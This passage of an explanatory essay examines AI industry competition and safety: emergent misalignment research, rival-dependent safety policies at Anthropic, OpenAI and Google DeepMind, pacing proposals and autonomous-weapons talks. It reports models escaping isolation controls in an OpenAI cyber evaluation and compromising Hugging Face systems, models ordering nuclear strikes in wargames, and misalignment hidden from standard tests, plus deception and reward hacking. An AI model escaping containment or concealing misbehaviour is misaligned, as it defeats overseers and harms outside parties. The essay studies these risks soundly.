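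There are good reasons to doubt that a real crisis would go this way. The models had sole command, with no generals to object and no population to protect. Each game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat war as a contest. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use high by historical standards, but a fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game. He argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. An officer can also reject a model's advice, although the Israeli officers' accounts suggest that people under pressure may stop checking it.

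The games also cannot isolate the effect of rivalry, because all of them were confrontations. They do show how much a model's caution depends on the setting. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions, yet it ordered nuclear strikes in a role-playing game. A government that relied on either result alone would misjudge how the model behaves.

### Whether permissive training spreads

Training a model to be more permissive for one customer might also change its behaviour on other subjects. Betley and colleagues found that narrow training on harmful data, such as insecure code, could make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

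Emergent misalignment is real but irregular. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it affects some questions much more than others, and activity inside the model before the narrow training partly predicts which ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It was worse in larger models, which is worrying because governments usually want the most capable ones. But stopping the training early prevented it in most cases, and the models kept over 90% of their skill at the intended task.

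One explanation is that narrow training strengthens an undesirable persona the model already contains. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that resembled such a persona. When they blocked it during training, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0. Others think the model picks up the intention its training examples imply, or that the training process itself is responsible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open and notes that scores can change substantially when a different model judges the same answers.

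The same paper treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate problems. A model that answers more dangerous questions has not necessarily become deceptive or hostile. This distinction matters for a model like Claude Gov. Training examples that show an authorised analyst getting help with lawful work imply no bad intention. If implied intention causes emergent misalignment, training on these examples should affect the model's other behaviour less than training on insecure code does. If the amount of training matters instead, harmless examples may offer less protection. Both predictions are inferences, since these experiments used harmful or risky data, not lawful military questions.

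Some remedies also appear to hide the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes models that pass standard tests but misbehave when the context resembles their narrow training. A government model could therefore behave normally in a civilian test but differently when given a military document.

Permissiveness could also spread from a government model to a developer's other products. Training a separate copy and not reusing its data should prevent this, but the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves little time to make one. A developer might find it easier to train one model that suits both the Pentagon and the public. If its competitors did this first, it would face strong pressure to follow, but there is no public evidence that any company has trained a shared model for this reason.

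### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could isolate the effect of rivalry by training copies of one model to write sales pitches for the same products and audience. Some copies would earn a reward when customers gave a pitch a high rating. Others would earn it only when customers preferred the pitch to one from a competing model. A third group would train on randomly chosen pitches, since extra practice at writing advertisements might by itself increase exaggeration.

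The researchers would then count false claims in copies that had become equally persuasive. If the copies with competitors made more false claims, and the number grew as the researchers added competitors, rivalry would be the likely cause. If the copies trained on ratings were just as dishonest, the problem would be the reward for popularity, and a monopolist's model could have it too. Repeating the test with customers who can check the facts would show whether better-informed buyers prevent the dishonesty.

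Testing whether permissive training spreads beyond its intended uses would require a developer's cooperation. An outside tester could give a government model and the commercial model it came from the same lawful military questions, plainly illegal military requests and dangerous civilian requests. Some of the civilian requests should come with military documents, in case the government model is more permissive only in that context. If the government model answered more of the lawful questions but treated the other requests the same way, the developer would have kept the training's effects narrow.

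Neither experiment would show why a developer chose to train a model that way. Finding out would require internal documents, such as dated records of the developer's targets for refusals.

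## Company safety commitments that depend on rivals, and proposals for joint limits

Developers rarely publish their reasons for training a model one way rather than another. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say in their safety frameworks how a competitor's behaviour could change their own safety precautions. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and the clauses about competitors apply whether or not the customer is a military.

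### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

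In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the general commitment to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

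For a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would have to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether it promises to delay a model now depends largely on what it knows about its competitors.

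| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
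| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else, such as a close competitor with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two promises cover only what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

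The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The reports let outsiders see when Anthropic relies on the argument but give them no power to stop it. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

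### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had found that tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models are available before the studies finish. Anthropic also complained that the US government now put competitiveness ahead of safety. Finally,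 it said that some of the safeguards it might eventually have needed were beyond any one company, and cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Competition explains why Anthropic would go ahead without meeting its old requirements, but not why it might fail to meet them, since even a monopolist could not buy security that does not exist. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model, but only while it has a clear lead, so its own rules make the decision depend on competition. These rules state only what the company intends, and a company might rather blame its rivals than admit to wanting revenue. They are still more direct evidence than Google or Meta has provided about their limits on military use.

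Anthropic made the change without a rival forcing it to. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause and careless competitors would not, "has not yet arisen". In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader likewise gives up safety before anyone overtakes it.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, yet Anthropic kept its two military red lines. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon influenced the rewrite. A developer that refuses a use loses a customer, who may also retaliate, whereas a developer that pauses for a long time could lose its place among the leaders.

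Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as firmer than it proved to be. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was replacing hard commitments with its own judgment that benefits exceed risks, but he thought it more honest to break a commitment openly than to break it quietly later. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. People who trusted the company because of such assurances now have less reason to trust its remaining ones.

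### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, classes dangerous capabilities as High if they make existing threats significantly worse and Critical if they create a new kind of threat. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

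These conditions could have been looser, but they weaken as the competitor's safeguards get worse. Suppose another company's model already helps anyone break into a power grid's control systems. If OpenAI's model refuses a hacker, the hacker can use the other model, so OpenAI could argue that its refusals no longer prevent much harm. OpenAI would then need to be only slightly more protective than the most careless developer.

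Competitors also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not attach the same conditions to this factor.

The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless everyone adopts them. Google wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. This clause is the vaguest of the three because it does not specify how careless a competitor would have to be or how far Google could then relax its safeguards.

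OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about their competitors differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or careful. Companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so a developer will usually be uncertain. OpenAI's rule would then require it to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic's would not require a delay. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because it also promises some protections unconditionally and because delaying a whole model is a much bigger sacrifice than keeping a filter on.

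A commitment that depends on rivals can also make a developer more cautious. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The leader would then have one fewer rival and less reason to hurry. But OpenAI would decide whether the project qualified, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to find fault with the leader's values.

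### Whether a careful developer should stop alone

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that the danger comes from every developer's models together, so a pause by one company removes only its own share. It also argues that a company that pauses for long can no longer study the most advanced models and has less influence on lawmakers and competitors. If its competitors are more careless and would reach the same capabilities within months, the pause might delay those capabilities only briefly and leave the more careless companies in the lead.

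This argument is weaker the more a leader speeds up its rivals. Rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs, and each impressive release gives them a reason to hurry. If the leader paused, they would have less new material to train on and less reason to hurry. The argument also requires the company to actually be more careful than its rivals, which every developer can easily believe about itself.

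The main objection is that if all developers reason this way, their commitments bind nobody. Suppose three developers each promise to delay if they have strong evidence that all the others are careful. Two have good safeguards and publish the evidence, but the third publishes nothing. Neither of the first two has to delay, because neither has strong evidence about every competitor. If the third also published good evidence, all three promises would take effect. Conditional promises can therefore help preserve caution that everyone has already demonstrated, but they are a poor way to make developers careful in the first place.

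OpenAI did slow down alone in August 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models had got past the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were also early signs that a new model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

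None of these steps depended on a competitor doing the same, so a developer under intense competition can evidently slow down when its own systems alarm it. But two weeks is too short to test whether it would accept losing the lead. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* was describing the safeguards for Astra's release. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, yet it put Astra in that category while still citing the 2025 version. Constantin (2026) had reported the promised revision in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it had not come in time.

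### Proposals to slow every developer

If a developer would lose too much by stopping alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to everyone. One example is the minimum safety level in the race model, which reduced the danger when it applied to both teams.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Such tools might let companies and governments check that others are keeping to a limit, which would make them more likely to accept one. The letter itself would not change any company's incentives. The signatories could speak only for themselves, so neither their employers nor foreign governments were parties to it.

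Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is much narrower than a general pause, which Amodei opposes, because a company could keep selling its existing models and using them for research. But if it made two such leaps in a year, a 90-day wait after each would keep its best model out of its own research for about half the year.

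Such a law would change the incentive that Anthropic blamed for its retreat. A developer would no longer lose ground to domestic competitors by waiting, because they would have to wait too. Companies would also not need to trust one another's promises.

The wait would be hard to enforce. Engineers may ask a model for help many times a day, and an inspector would have to work out which model wrote a piece of code that went into training. Good records would help. Anthropic's current policy includes a plan to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. A government inspector could use similar logs, but a company that wanted to cheat could leave the forbidden work out of them, so inspectors would also need to talk to staff.

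OpenAI began trying a voluntary version of such inspection in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes over what the assessors may publish. This is useful practice, but a company can end voluntary inspections, and a law could prevent that by requiring them.

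The law would not cover developers beyond the reach of American courts, most importantly those in China. If Chinese developers were three months behind, a single 90-day wait could use up much of the American lead. The lead might shrink by less than that because the wait would apply to only one use of the strongest models, but the plan's supporters still need to address the possibility that China does not adopt a similar rule. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. That would take time, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already described political institutions as slow.

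### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

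Such an agreement would remove the reward for being the first to pass a limit without safeguards, as long as everyone who might reach it had joined. Developers would also need a common measure of capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

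Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the passage has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit might be a score that no developer could go below without first demonstrating its safeguards.

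A model's error in predicting text is a convenient measure because it is a single number, developers already track it, and they can calculate it before the model has learned to do anything useful for customers. But to compare companies, an inspector would have to test every model on the same text and keep that text secret, since a model predicts a passage unusually well if it has seen it in training. The record that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) used the company's own code, so it does not allow that comparison.

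Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had paused this training in August, and its announcement listed deception and reward hacking (earning high rewards without doing what the developers wanted) among the behaviours that would become more dangerous as models improved. A limit based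 on perplexity alone could shift effort towards a riskier way of building the same capabilities. Adding direct tests of dangerous skills would help, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that such tests often produce ambiguous results.

The proposal also would not cover any company that declined to join or any government that wanted more capable models for itself. Altman and Brockman indirectly acknowledged the problem with governments, writing that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems".

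### Antitrust law and regulatory capture

An agreement among developers could also break antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers, such as fixing prices or jointly producing less. To customers, several companies agreeing not to build a better model looks much like jointly producing less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* examines four concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up a market and sharing commercially sensitive information.

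The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Joint safety tests and accident reports don't restrict anyone's products, although they might reveal commercial secrets. An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold restricts output directly, but this kind of cooperation would also do the most to slow a race. Until 2024, US regulators had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

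Even a mistaken fear of prosecution can prevent cooperation. During the Pentagon negotiations, for example, OpenAI believed that antitrust law forbade it to compare contract terms with Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets its members voluntarily share safety information, but in 2025 it did not include Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. Its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

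Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the limits itself so that companies would not need to agree with each other. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI favours both joint action by developers and government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

Proposals to set limits by law also raise suspicions of self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a newcomer can. A compulsory wait could also make it harder for a challenger to overtake, because the challenger would have to stop too as soon as it made a large advance.

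Companies trapped in a race they all dislike would welcome a common rule, but so would companies that wanted to stop competing and keep their positions, so the support of so many competitors does not settle the question. It is more informative that the wait would first restrict the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and that Anthropic has separately recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Sacks's charge would become much stronger if lawmakers let the leading companies write the tests or choose the inspectors. Even then, a self-interested proposal could make AI safer, just as strict maintenance rules may benefit an established airline and also prevent crashes.

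### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have been trying for much longer to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but the states did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

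An army may want autonomous weapons because it fears facing an enemy that has them, since they can react faster than a person and keep working when jamming cuts their radio links. A treaty could reduce that fear if each side believed the other would comply. A non-binding text would reduce it much less, though it might establish a norm that makes open violations embarrassing.

A rule requiring human approval of attacks would be even harder to check than a limit on training. Two drones can differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an army could change that software overnight. Inspectors could count missiles or watch a nuclear test site, but they would learn little from looking at the drones. They might ask for records of who approved each attack, but armies at war are unlikely to hand those over. A rule against weapons designed to attack people would be somewhat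 easier to check than one requiring a certain quality of human judgment, because investigators could examine what the weapons had hit.

The drafters also have to decide what human control means. The United States could accept rules as flexible as the Pentagon's directive without giving up any weapon it now plans. But a requirement that a person approve each target would rule out many of the weapons that make an agreement seem urgent. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating about a year before the experts' deadline.

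The conference works by consensus, so the states most reluctant to accept limits can weaken or block the text. States that want a stronger treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did in 1997 with the ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia.
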